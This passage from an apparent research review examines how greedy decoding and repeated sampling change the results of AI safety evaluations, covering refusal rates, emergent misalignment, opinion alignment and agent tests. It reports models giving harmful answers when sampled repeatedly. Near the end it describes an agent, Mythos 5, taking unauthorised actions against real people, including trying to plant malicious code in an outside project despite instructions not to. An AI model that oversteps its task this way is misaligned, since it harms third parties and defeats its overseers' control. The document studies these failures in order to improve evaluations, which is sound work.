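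Qi and colleagues compared the token probabilities of each of these models with those of its base model on 330 harmful answers, and found that they differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. They also had base models continue from a refusal opening. The Llama-2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Base models have already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers by changing only the opening.

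Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops there. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts by helping and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, almost none of those answers begin harmfully, so training can rarely penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

The opening words therefore mostly determine whether the model refuses. In a model trained this way, the probability of opening with a refusal is close to the refusal rate, and a sample that begins differently will often go on to comply. Greedy decoding always picks the same opening for a given prompt, so it shows nothing about the other responses the model could give.

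This is true only of models trained in particular ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version had about three times the total effect in reducing the probability of harmful tokens, by the paper's measure, and the effect lasted well beyond the start of the response. A model trained this way could begin as if complying and then refuse, so its first-token probabilities would overstate how often it complies.

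*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the clearest case of a greedy test missing a change in the probabilities. It examines Booster, a defence that developers apply in advance to keep a model safe even if someone later trains it on harmful examples. After such training, the defended model looked safe under greedy decoding but gave harmful answers when sampled. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones while the top token stayed the same. The paper calls this "compliant leakage".

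A hypothetical example shows how much the harm rate could rise without changing the greedy answer from a refusal. Suppose responses that open with "I" refuse and all others comply. If the probability of "I" drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the harm rate rises from 10% to 45%, but the greedy answer is still a refusal. If the compliant responses are split among several openings, "I" could fall to 0.30 and still be the most probable opening, with a harm rate of 70%.

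A developer who tested the model with greedy decoding before and after would see no difference. According to the paper, Booster also fails to detect the shift, because its training signal is based on single tokens and single training steps. The proposed remedy penalises the leakage throughout the later training, and it consistently reduced harmful answers under sampling.

### How often does the majority comply?

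Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each prompt. At their lowest sampling temperature, 1, Qwen2.5-7B refused in 94.2% of samples on the largest set of prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B refused in 99.7% of samples on the smallest set.

These averages limit how many of the prompts refused under greedy decoding could get compliant answers in most samples. If a given share of prompts had compliance rates above one half, the average compliance rate would be more than half that share. So if only 5.8% of samples were anything other than clear refusals, fewer than 11.7% of the prompts can have usually gotten compliant answers. For Llama, the limit is 0.6%. The true shares could be much lower, because many prompts with a small chance of compliance would produce the same average.

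Minority compliance was more common. Of the prompts that Llama refused under greedy decoding, 3% had at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten samples, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for Qwen may be too low, because Howard and colleagues sampled it with top-p truncation at 0.8, which can remove a compliant opening even when its probability is nearly 20%.

Howard and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and it predicted very accurately whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. For most prompts, then, the refusal doesn't seem to be an accident of how probability is divided among possible openings. A model that usually complies can still refuse under greedy decoding, but this can't have happened often in these tests.

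### When the bias runs the other way

Greedy decoding exaggerates a bad behaviour if that behaviour has a stock opening and the good alternatives don't. For example, an AI agent that failed to finish a task might falsely report "Done" with a probability of 0.40, while its honest reports begin in three different ways with a combined probability of 0.60, none above 0.25. A greedy test would record a false report every time, although the agent would be honest in most samples.

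Refusing a harmless request can itself be bad behaviour, because it makes a chatbot less useful. The stock refusal opening that makes a model look safer on harmful prompts could also make it look more restrictive on harmless ones.

In a multiple-choice format, compliant answers have a short, uniform opening because each is a single letter. Epifantsev and colleagues found that their models almost always chose a letter, even for questions they refused in most open-ended samples. The format changed the distribution itself, so this isn't an error of greedy decoding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the usual refusal token had a probability below 1% on such questions, so sampling would rarely have produced a refusal either.

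Howard and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of prompts, with both harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, sampling at a temperature of 2 led to fewer refusals than greedy decoding in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt set, and to more in two. On harmless prompts, sampling led to more answers in 11 combinations and fewer in ten. The largest increase was for Gemma-4-E4B, which answered 71.0% of one set of harmless prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% when sampled.

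These results fit a bias towards refusal on harmful prompts, but the evidence on harmless prompts is mixed. A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities, so part of the difference comes from the temperature, not greedy decoding. Incoherent answers counted as failures on both kinds of prompt, which lowered the sampled scores, especially for Qwen3.8-27B.

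## What happens when safety tests are repeated with sampling?

When researchers sample the same prompts many times, they get harmful answers to many requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding. For one model, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% when researchers counted every request that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Studies that report the average rate per answer find much smaller differences, and in one of them the models complied least at the highest temperature.

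### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The 74.0% comes from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Its 313 harmful requests are from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and contain no wording designed to trick the model. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1. A small language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

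| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to five requests, but at least one of its sampled answers was harmful for about 230. Some of these harmful answers were hedged. When asked how to make a fake passport, the model refused in one sample, but in another it warned that this was illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes". That answer scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

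Sampling also changed which model looked safer. According to the study's text, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. In the study's table, the two models tied under greedy decoding, but Llama still did worse after 10,000 samples.

The study concludes that tests that sample only one or a few answers per prompt can make a model seem safer than it is. Some alignment tests already sample hundreds of answers per prompt, but the study argues that even this is probably too few to understand how prone a model is to misbehave.

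### At least one harmful answer, or the average rate?

The two columns of the table measure different things. If a request has a harm rate of p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sampled answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The greedy column is based on one answer per request and the sampled column on 10,000. We would therefore expect a large difference between the columns even if greedy answers were harmful exactly as often as sampled ones.

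A fair comparison uses the average harm rate per sample, which is the chance that a request picked at random from the list and sent once gets a harmful answer. The study doesn't report this average, but its figures give a possible range. Each of the requests behind Llama's 74.0% got between one and 10,000 harmful answers, so between 0.0074% and 74% of all the samples were harmful. The greedy score of 1.6% is within that range.

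If all of those requests had a harm rate of 0.1%, the average would be 0.074%, and the greedy test would have overstated the harm about twentyfold. If they all had a rate of 10%, the average would be 7.4%, and the greedy test would have understated it by a factor of more than four. In both cases, nearly all of these requests would get at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the table would look the same.

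The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 100 requests. Model A has a harm rate of 5% on 10 of the requests and never gives a harmful answer to the others. Model B has a harm rate of 0.1% on 80 of the requests.

| Samples per request | Model A: requests with a harmful answer | Model B: requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
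| 100 | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 80% |

A user who asks once is about six times as likely to get a harmful answer from Model A as from Model B. Beyond about 134 samples per request, however, Model B looks worse. Llama and Qwen could have switched ranks for the same reason. The ranking under repeated sampling depends on how each model's harmful answers are spread over the requests, and we can't infer from that ranking which model is more likely to harm a user who asks once.

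Counting requests with at least one harmful answer makes sense if the concern is a persistent user. Someone who can regenerate answers without limit needs only one harmful answer, which takes 1/p tries on average if each try has probability p of producing one. If the product decoded greedily, asking again would usually bring the same refusal. The study's comparison is fair for this purpose, and it shows that a refusal under greedy decoding is weak evidence of what a patient user can get from a model that samples.

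Larsen estimated how many tries it takes to get full compliance. Of the study's 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. The expected number of tries was two or fewer for half of these, and five or fewer for 69%. These figures leave out most prompts on which compliance is rare. A prompt with a compliance rate of 0.1% has only a 2% chance of producing compliance in 20 answers, but would almost certainly produce it in 10,000.

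### Studies that report an average rate

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) applied a method from reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component repeatedly to learn how often it fails. The first experiment collected 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature from Gemma 3N E4B, a small open-weight model. The model failed in about 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

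These failure rates are averages per answer, so we can compare them directly. Sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the rate by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of a little over a third. A tester who used only temperature 0 would have underestimated the problem but still seen most of it.

Broadwater also writes that the estimated failure rate rises with the number of samples, and concludes that small samples underestimate the risk. But an average failure rate shouldn't rise with the number of samples. If a model fails in 5% of its answers, the average will be 5% whether each prompt is sampled once or 100 times. A small sample makes the estimate noisier, but not lower on average. The share of prompts with at least one failure does grow as more samples are taken.

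Sampling one answer per request takes about the same compute as generating one greedy answer, but it gives an estimate of the average harm rate that is right on average. With 313 requests and an average harm rate of 5%, the standard error of that estimate would be at most 1.2 percentage points. The greedy score could be wrong by much more, and repeating the greedy run wouldn't correct it.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) drew 1,024 samples for each of 100 harmful requests from three small models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B). A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was toxic. For all three models, the samples scored higher on average than the greedy answer.

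That result supports the claim that greedy testing understates harm, but the averages in the published comparison come from one request per model. For the full set, Scholten and colleagues report an upper bound on each request's harm rate, which is the highest rate compatible with the samples at 99% confidence. Even if none of 1,024 answers were toxic, this bound would be about 0.45%. When the greedy answer is harmless, the bound is therefore evidence of harm only if it is well above that level. The samples also used top-p truncation at 0.9 and stopped after 128 tokens, so they could have missed rare openings and harm late in an answer.

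Howard and colleagues sampled responses to prompts that seven models had answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples were harmful on average, depending on the model. Sampling could only match or exceed the greedy harm rate, which was zero because the researchers had selected prompts with harmless greedy answers. The increase was small even at this very high temperature.

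Their results on refused prompts show that the wording can change without the behaviour changing. At the same temperature, 43% of samples differed from the greedy refusal within the first four tokens, but about half of those still began with a recognisable refusal.

### The same average with a different spread

Scholten and colleagues also studied unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular information from a trained model. They trained Phi-1.5 to forget some of the answers to TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the model's replies resembled the answers it was supposed to have forgotten.

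Two older unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, had greedy scores of 0.32 and 0.33. Their average sampled scores were the same, so the greedy test accurately measured the average leak for these methods. Individual answers still varied considerably, and some revealed much more than the average. Two methods could also have identical greedy scores on a single question but very different distributions of sampled scores.

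Whether this spread matters depends on the harm. If an answer can reveal a password, a model that usually reveals nothing but sometimes reveals everything is dangerous in a way its average doesn't show. If the harm grows in proportion to the information leaked, the average may be enough.

Another of their unlearning tests, on a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, did show a difference in average rates. None of the model's greedy answers contained the keyword that would reveal the correct answer. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. At 1,024 samples per question, this requires roughly 80 answers with the keyword for each of those questions, so the average rate over all questions was about 3% or more. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, so they don't all prove that the model remembered the books.

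To close the gap, Scholten and colleagues trained models to have low entropy on the questions they were supposed to forget. As they strengthened this training, the variety of the answers to those questions approached zero. Lowering the temperature also reduces variety, but it does so on every other subject too. A greedy answer gives a fair picture of a model trained this way, because the training has removed most of the alternatives.

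### Why compliance can fall at a higher temperature

Larsen found the opposite pattern. Labels became less stable as the temperature rose, but the compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1. On these prompts, a greedy test would have made the models look more compliant than they were under plain sampling.

Larsen's suggested explanation is that some high-temperature answers are too incoherent to help with the harmful request. The study didn't test this, but its scoring is consistent with it. The judge had no separate label for nonsense, so an answer that became incoherent before reaching the harmful content would probably count as a refusal or partial compliance.

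Studies differ in how they score incoherent text. Broadwater counts incoherent answers as failures, so more nonsense would raise the failure rate there but lower the compliance rate in Larsen's test. In its separate tests of flattery and invented facts, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* counted an answer as bad behaviour only if a judge also gave it at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. Under that rule, nonsense doesn't add to the count of bad behaviour, but it still lowers the rate because it is included in the total number of answers.

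Switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 can change how often the model complies, and it can also make the model worse at carrying out what it has started. A tester interested in dispositions would want to report these two effects separately.

### How judge errors add up

Every extra sample also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. Among requests that the model always answers harmlessly, a greedy test would flag 0.1%, while a test that looks for any harmful answer in 10,000 samples would flag practically all of them. To keep that share below 5%, the judge could mislabel no more than about 1 in 195,000 harmless answers.

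Beyer and colleagues warn that tests with many trials can overstate harm for this reason, and recommend checking the flagged answers by hand. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests. They found at least one harmful answer to every request when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, but to only half of the requests when a language model judged the answers.

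The results for Olmo-3-7B limit how much of the increase in the 10,000-sample test could be due to judge errors. The judge found no harmful answer from this model to 82.1% of the requests. Even if every harmful label for the model was a mistake, and the judge was equally likely to err on any answer, its error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, the judge would wrongly find a harmful answer to about 18% of requests for each of the other models, far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

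This check depends on the judge being as accurate on Llama's answers as on Olmo's, which may not be the case. Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between two common judges varied by model and reached 24%. A stock refusal is also easier to label than an answer that gives a warning and then general information. The judge could therefore make more errors on a model with more varied answers, even if that model were no more harmful.

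Taking more samples makes an average harm rate more precise, but it doesn't increase or reduce the bias from judge errors. If the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 11 in 10,000 however many samples we take, and about ten out of every eleven flagged answers will be false alarms.

Judges can also disagree by more than the effect a tester is trying to measure. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers from two of the models. Their labels matched on 89.1% of the answers, but Llama labeled 5.6% as fully compliant and Claude labeled 8.3%. That difference of 2.7 percentage points is larger than the increase Broadwater found between temperature 0 and temperature 1.

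The share of prompts whose label changes also grows with the number of samples, since one different label in 20 is enough. If a judge mislabelled 1% of answers at random, about 18% of perfectly stable prompts would get at least one wrong label. The 18% to 28% of prompts with changing labels in Larsen's test therefore can't be a measure of the models alone.

Larsen checked whether judge error caused some of the label changes. Qwen2.5-7B's five greedy runs produced identical text for 154 prompts, but the Claude judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for only one of 643. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the two judges agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the removed answers may have been real borderline behaviour, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to judge error.

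The share of prompts whose labels changed also depended on how partial compliance was scored. Across the four models, it averaged 24.9% when partial answers had their own category, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. So for more than half of the prompts with unstable labels under the three-way scoring, the labels switched only between refusal and partial answer.

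Random judge errors are less likely to explain the prompts where fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. The judge would have to make at least five errors on a perfectly stable prompt to put it in this group. At an error rate of 1%, that would almost never happen unless the errors were concentrated on particular prompts.

A single label is unreliable for unstable prompts. Larsen found that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B, chosen at random from the 20, matched the most common label for 92.5% of prompts. With ten answers, the match rose to 97.8%. A greedy answer matched the majority of five greedy runs for 98.7% of prompts, but this only measures how repeatable greedy tests are and doesn't show how well they represent sampled behaviour.

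### How strong is the case against greedy testing?

Beyer and colleagues criticize safety evaluations for using only greedy decoding, as well as for small prompt sets, inconsistent implementations and judges that nobody has checked on the models being tested. Chatbots usually don't run with greedy decoding, and testers who use it cannot reduce noise by averaging over repeated runs. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic conditions and judging each one separately.

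Their criticism implies that a greedy test can exaggerate a weakness as well as hide one, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer under greedy decoding may not get one reliably from a deployed chatbot. The evidence fits this view better than a general claim that greedy tests make models look safe.

More samples wouldn't fix the other faults on the list. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts produce harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful answers on new prompts of the same kind runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Sampling each of the 150 prompts thousands of times would give a very precise rate for those prompts, but it wouldn't make them more representative of other requests. Beyer and colleagues also present an opposing view, that the field has made progress with imperfect tests and that small, cheap tests let researchers try ideas quickly.

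*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that "deterministic inference kills" because it hides a model's uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare harmful answers. Its safety chapter compares one greedy answer per prompt with eight samples. The share of prompts with a harmful answer rises from 6% to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3% to 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

This comparison has the same problem as the one with 10,000 samples, although using only eight samples narrows the range of possible rates. For Llama, 32% of prompts had at least one harmful sample out of eight, so between 4% and 32% of all samples were harmful. Its greedy score of 6% is within that range. For the DeepSeek model, the range is 3.5% to 28%, which is above its greedy score of 3%, but possibly by only half a percentage point. The paper's risk charts also label the result for a single random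 sample as greedy, even though only the random sample's harmfulness depends on chance.

The paper also claims that greedy testing hides more of the risk in stronger models. It measures how much the share of prompts with a harmful answer increases when the model is sampled eight times instead of giving one greedy answer. It then divides this increase by the share with eight samples. The resulting index is 0.45 for Mistral 7B and 0.89 for the DeepSeek model. But the increase is about 25 percentage points for both. The index is higher for the DeepSeek model because its share with eight samples is lower, at 28% compared with 55% for Mistral 7B.

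A more basic reason for caution is that the table's caption describes these results as "our simulations", and a similar table on reasoning refers to "simulated values". The models are also old by the standards of 2026. It is mathematically true that a harmless greedy answer can coexist with a substantial harm rate, but the numbers are better read as an illustration of this effect than as measurements of its size.

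Some results change little with repeated sampling. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested whether a score based on a model's internal state could predict harmful answers. The relationship between the score and harmful answers was about the same with one greedy answer per prompt as with five samples at a temperature of 1.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In the 10,000-sample test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 1-billion-parameter version on both measures, but Olmo-3-7B did better than Phi-4, which is about twice its size. The five models come from different developers with different training methods, so they are too few to show the effect of size. The models in Larsen's study have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the study doesn't establish whether larger ones are more stable.

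Broadwater tested four models, including GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, on about 225 prompts covering many kinds of risk. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, three models failed in roughly 7% to 11% of answers and the fourth in 31.9%. Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

According to Broadwater, models with similar scores in the first test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two in the second, and some changed places in the ranking. Some of the changes in rank could come from the scoring, because the first test used a benchmark scale that gives half marks for a refusal or partial compliance, while the second counted failures per answer. Broadwater acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly equivalent. Broadwater doesn't say which models changed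 places, so the results give little evidence about whether greedy answers represent GPT-4o or GPT-OSS-20B better than they represent a smaller model.

Beyer and colleagues cite research on defeating the most capable models' safeguards. In that research, sampling the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1 was often enough to get a harmful answer. As with the smaller models, this shows that the models can give harmful answers but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see one.

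Reasoning models add another source of variation, because the model may reason differently about the same prompt each time it is sampled and so reach a different answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* left these models out because of the computation required, but describes how to include them by treating the reasoning and the final answer as one sampled text and judging only the final answer. The harm rate then covers all the lines of reasoning the model might follow, each weighted by its probability, whereas a greedy test would follow only one.

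## Do values and misaligned behaviour show in one answer or only in rates?

Researchers test models with harmful requests, but they also ask harmless questions to learn about a model's values. Worrying answers to these questions may be a minority. For example, a model might express a wish to control people in one answer out of five and sound like an ordinary assistant in the other four.

### Malicious answers to harmless questions

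In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, using 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for showing interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

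A tester who recorded only the most common kind of answer to each question would have found little misalignment. If every question got the same number of samples, at most three of the eight questions and six of the 48 could have had mostly misaligned answers. A test with greedy decoding would probably have found about as little, unless the misaligned answers shared a stock opening. But sampling one answer to each question would very likely have revealed the problem, with a more than 80% chance of at least one misaligned answer for the eight questions and more than 90% for the 48.

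Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, show how fragile a majority verdict can be. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. At a temperature of 1, they sampled eight answers to each of 168 questions, and in a later experiment 16 answers to each of nine questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if the judge also found it coherent. The last column of the table shows misaligned answers as a share of coherent ones.

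| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned, 168 questions | Misaligned, 9 questions | Misaligned share of coherent answers, 9 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% | 51% |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% | 62% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | 41.7% | 53% |

If we classified each model by the majority of its answers, all three would count as aligned on the 168 questions. On the nine questions, the finance model would count as misaligned, and so would the other two if we left out incoherent answers. The rates show that all three have a substantial tendency to give misaligned answers, whichever questions and scoring we use.

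Haseeb and Tahir also compared the probabilities of two fixed answers to each of the nine questions, one aligned and one misaligned. The average log-probability per token differed by about 0.01 to 0.02. The misaligned answers were slightly more probable in the finance model, and the aligned ones were slightly more probable in the other two. Assuming natural logarithms, a difference of 0.013 per token makes one 200-token answer about 13 times as probable as another of the same length, yet the finance model gave misaligned answers only about half the time. Haseeb and Tahir caution that this comparison doesn't directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned answers.

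### What a misalignment rate depends on

Not every model develops emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein gave GPT-4o and 12 open models the beginnings of 240 sentences and sampled three completions of each at a temperature of 1. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly more misaligned in one run but not in the other. A rate measured in one trained model may therefore not hold for another model trained in the same way.

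The average can also hide whether bad answers come from many questions or only a few. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used 44 of the questions from Betley and colleagues. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% for misalignment, but its bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Wang and colleagues didn't find general misalignment in this model.

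The measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge, as it does in tests of refusal. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are unusual but harmless, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were then scored as misaligned. A rate of 6% is therefore hard to interpret without a control. Betley and colleagues' control, a model fine-tuned on secure code, didn't show the effect.

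Sampling may not be the only way to find such a tendency. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona", which fits the view of a model as a distribution over characters. Among the models they studied, the activity of such patterns on a single question accurately distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before any misalignment appeared in sampled answers. Signs of misalignment can therefore be present while a model processes one prompt, even if its answer is harmless.

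### Measuring moral choices

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues proposed measuring moral choices as distributions. They gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions. As with a per-prompt rate, they calculated the probability of each action by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that choose it. They averaged this probability over several ways of asking the question, then computed the entropy over the two actions.

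A model that always chooses the same action has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that chooses each action half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. In scenarios with an obvious right answer, most models chose the commonsense action. In ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, though some had clear preferences.

Costa and Vicente (2026) later applied repeated questioning to emergent misalignment in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of each of 100 characters, rating every item from 0 to 5 ten times per character. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's ratings were either 0 or 5. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the increase came from fine-tuning itself.

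Costa and Vicente sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which is nearly greedy. At that temperature, if a model gave one rating a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, the less likely rating would appear about once in a million answers. Yet for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item, the ten ratings from the insecure-code version of GPT-4o differed by four points or more. The secure-code version's ratings differed that much for two combinations, and the original model's for none.

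For those 109 combinations, the model had presumably given similar probabilities to ratings near opposite ends of the scale, but a single greedy rating would have looked like a firm moral judgement. Because the temperature was low, the study mostly shows how the likeliest ratings vary between characters and items. The spread would probably be wider at a temperature of 1.

### The right majority opinion with the wrong distribution

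Opinion surveys have no correct answers, so researchers compare a model's distribution of answers with a human population's. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls the closeness of this match "distributional alignment". Santurkar and colleagues compiled an influential test of this kind in 2023. It compared nine models with US demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

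For a question with N ordered options, their score is

1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps that probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. In this invented example, a population and two models respond to a statement with four options:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
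| Population | 30% | 35% | 20% | 15% | |
| Model A, sampled | 2% | 95% | 2% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Model A, greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Model B, sampled | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 0.98 |
| Model B, greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

Model A's most common opinion is the same as the population's, but the model almost never expresses the views of the 35% who disagree. Model B's distribution of opinions nearly matches the population's, although its most common opinion is different. Model A would score higher on a test that considered only the top answer.

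Real models tend to resemble Model A. *Speak vs. Know* cites 2025 work by Nicole Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which found that models' answer probabilities are too concentrated on one or two options. When researchers instead ask a model to state the percentages, those percentages are closer to the human ones. So a single answer that states percentages can describe a distribution of human opinion fairly well.

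But *Speak vs. Know* argues that the stated percentages match the distribution of human opinion, while the answer probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. A tester interested in the model's dispositions therefore needs the answer probabilities, even though they match human opinion less closely.

Whether greedy answers are good enough also depends on what the researcher wants to predict. *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (2024) found that greedy decoding from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters gave the lowest error for individual people. Raising the temperature tended to bring the answers closer to the population's distribution but made the individual predictions worse.

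Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement and we know nothing else about its members. Predicting "agree" for everyone is right for 60% of them. Predicting "agree" for a random 60% and "disagree" for the rest is right for only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²), but it reproduces the group's split.

More recent studies extend these comparisons beyond the United States. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' opinions tend to be closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers public opinion in Asia and weights the survey responses by demographic group so that they better represent the public.

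A chatbot could closely match public opinion without having stable opinions. If 60% of the public agrees with a statement, the chatbot can match that by agreeing in 60% of conversations, but which opinion a particular user gets is then a matter of chance.

### Running an AI agent more than once

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, so random choices can accumulate and two runs of the same task can end very differently. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an outside software project. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

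Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. A tester who ran the evaluation once would have had a 79% chance of seeing none. A tester who saw only the worst run couldn't have known whether such behaviour was common or rare.

AISI later replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

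Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. If they had done only one run with that section, they would most likely have concluded that the instruction worked.

When asked directly, with about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With more clarifications it gave this answer more often, but it kept attacking just as consistently. Sampling thousands of answers about whether the attack was acceptable would not have revealed how the model behaved during the task.

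Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, with two to five runs per scenario, and counted how many runs reached the final stage of an unsanctioned attack.

| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
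| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

If we classified each model by what it did in most runs, only Mythos 5 would count as an attacker. But five other models also reached the final stage, including GPT-6 Astra in nearly a third of its runs. Even hundreds of runs are too few to rank the models with the lowest rates. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 comes from a single run, and if the runs were independent, the zero for Opus 5.5 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%.

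A rate of zero doesn't show that a model lacks a tendency. When GPT-5.5 didn't go ahead with an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. Those obstacles may have hidden a disposition to attack that would appear where attacking was easier.

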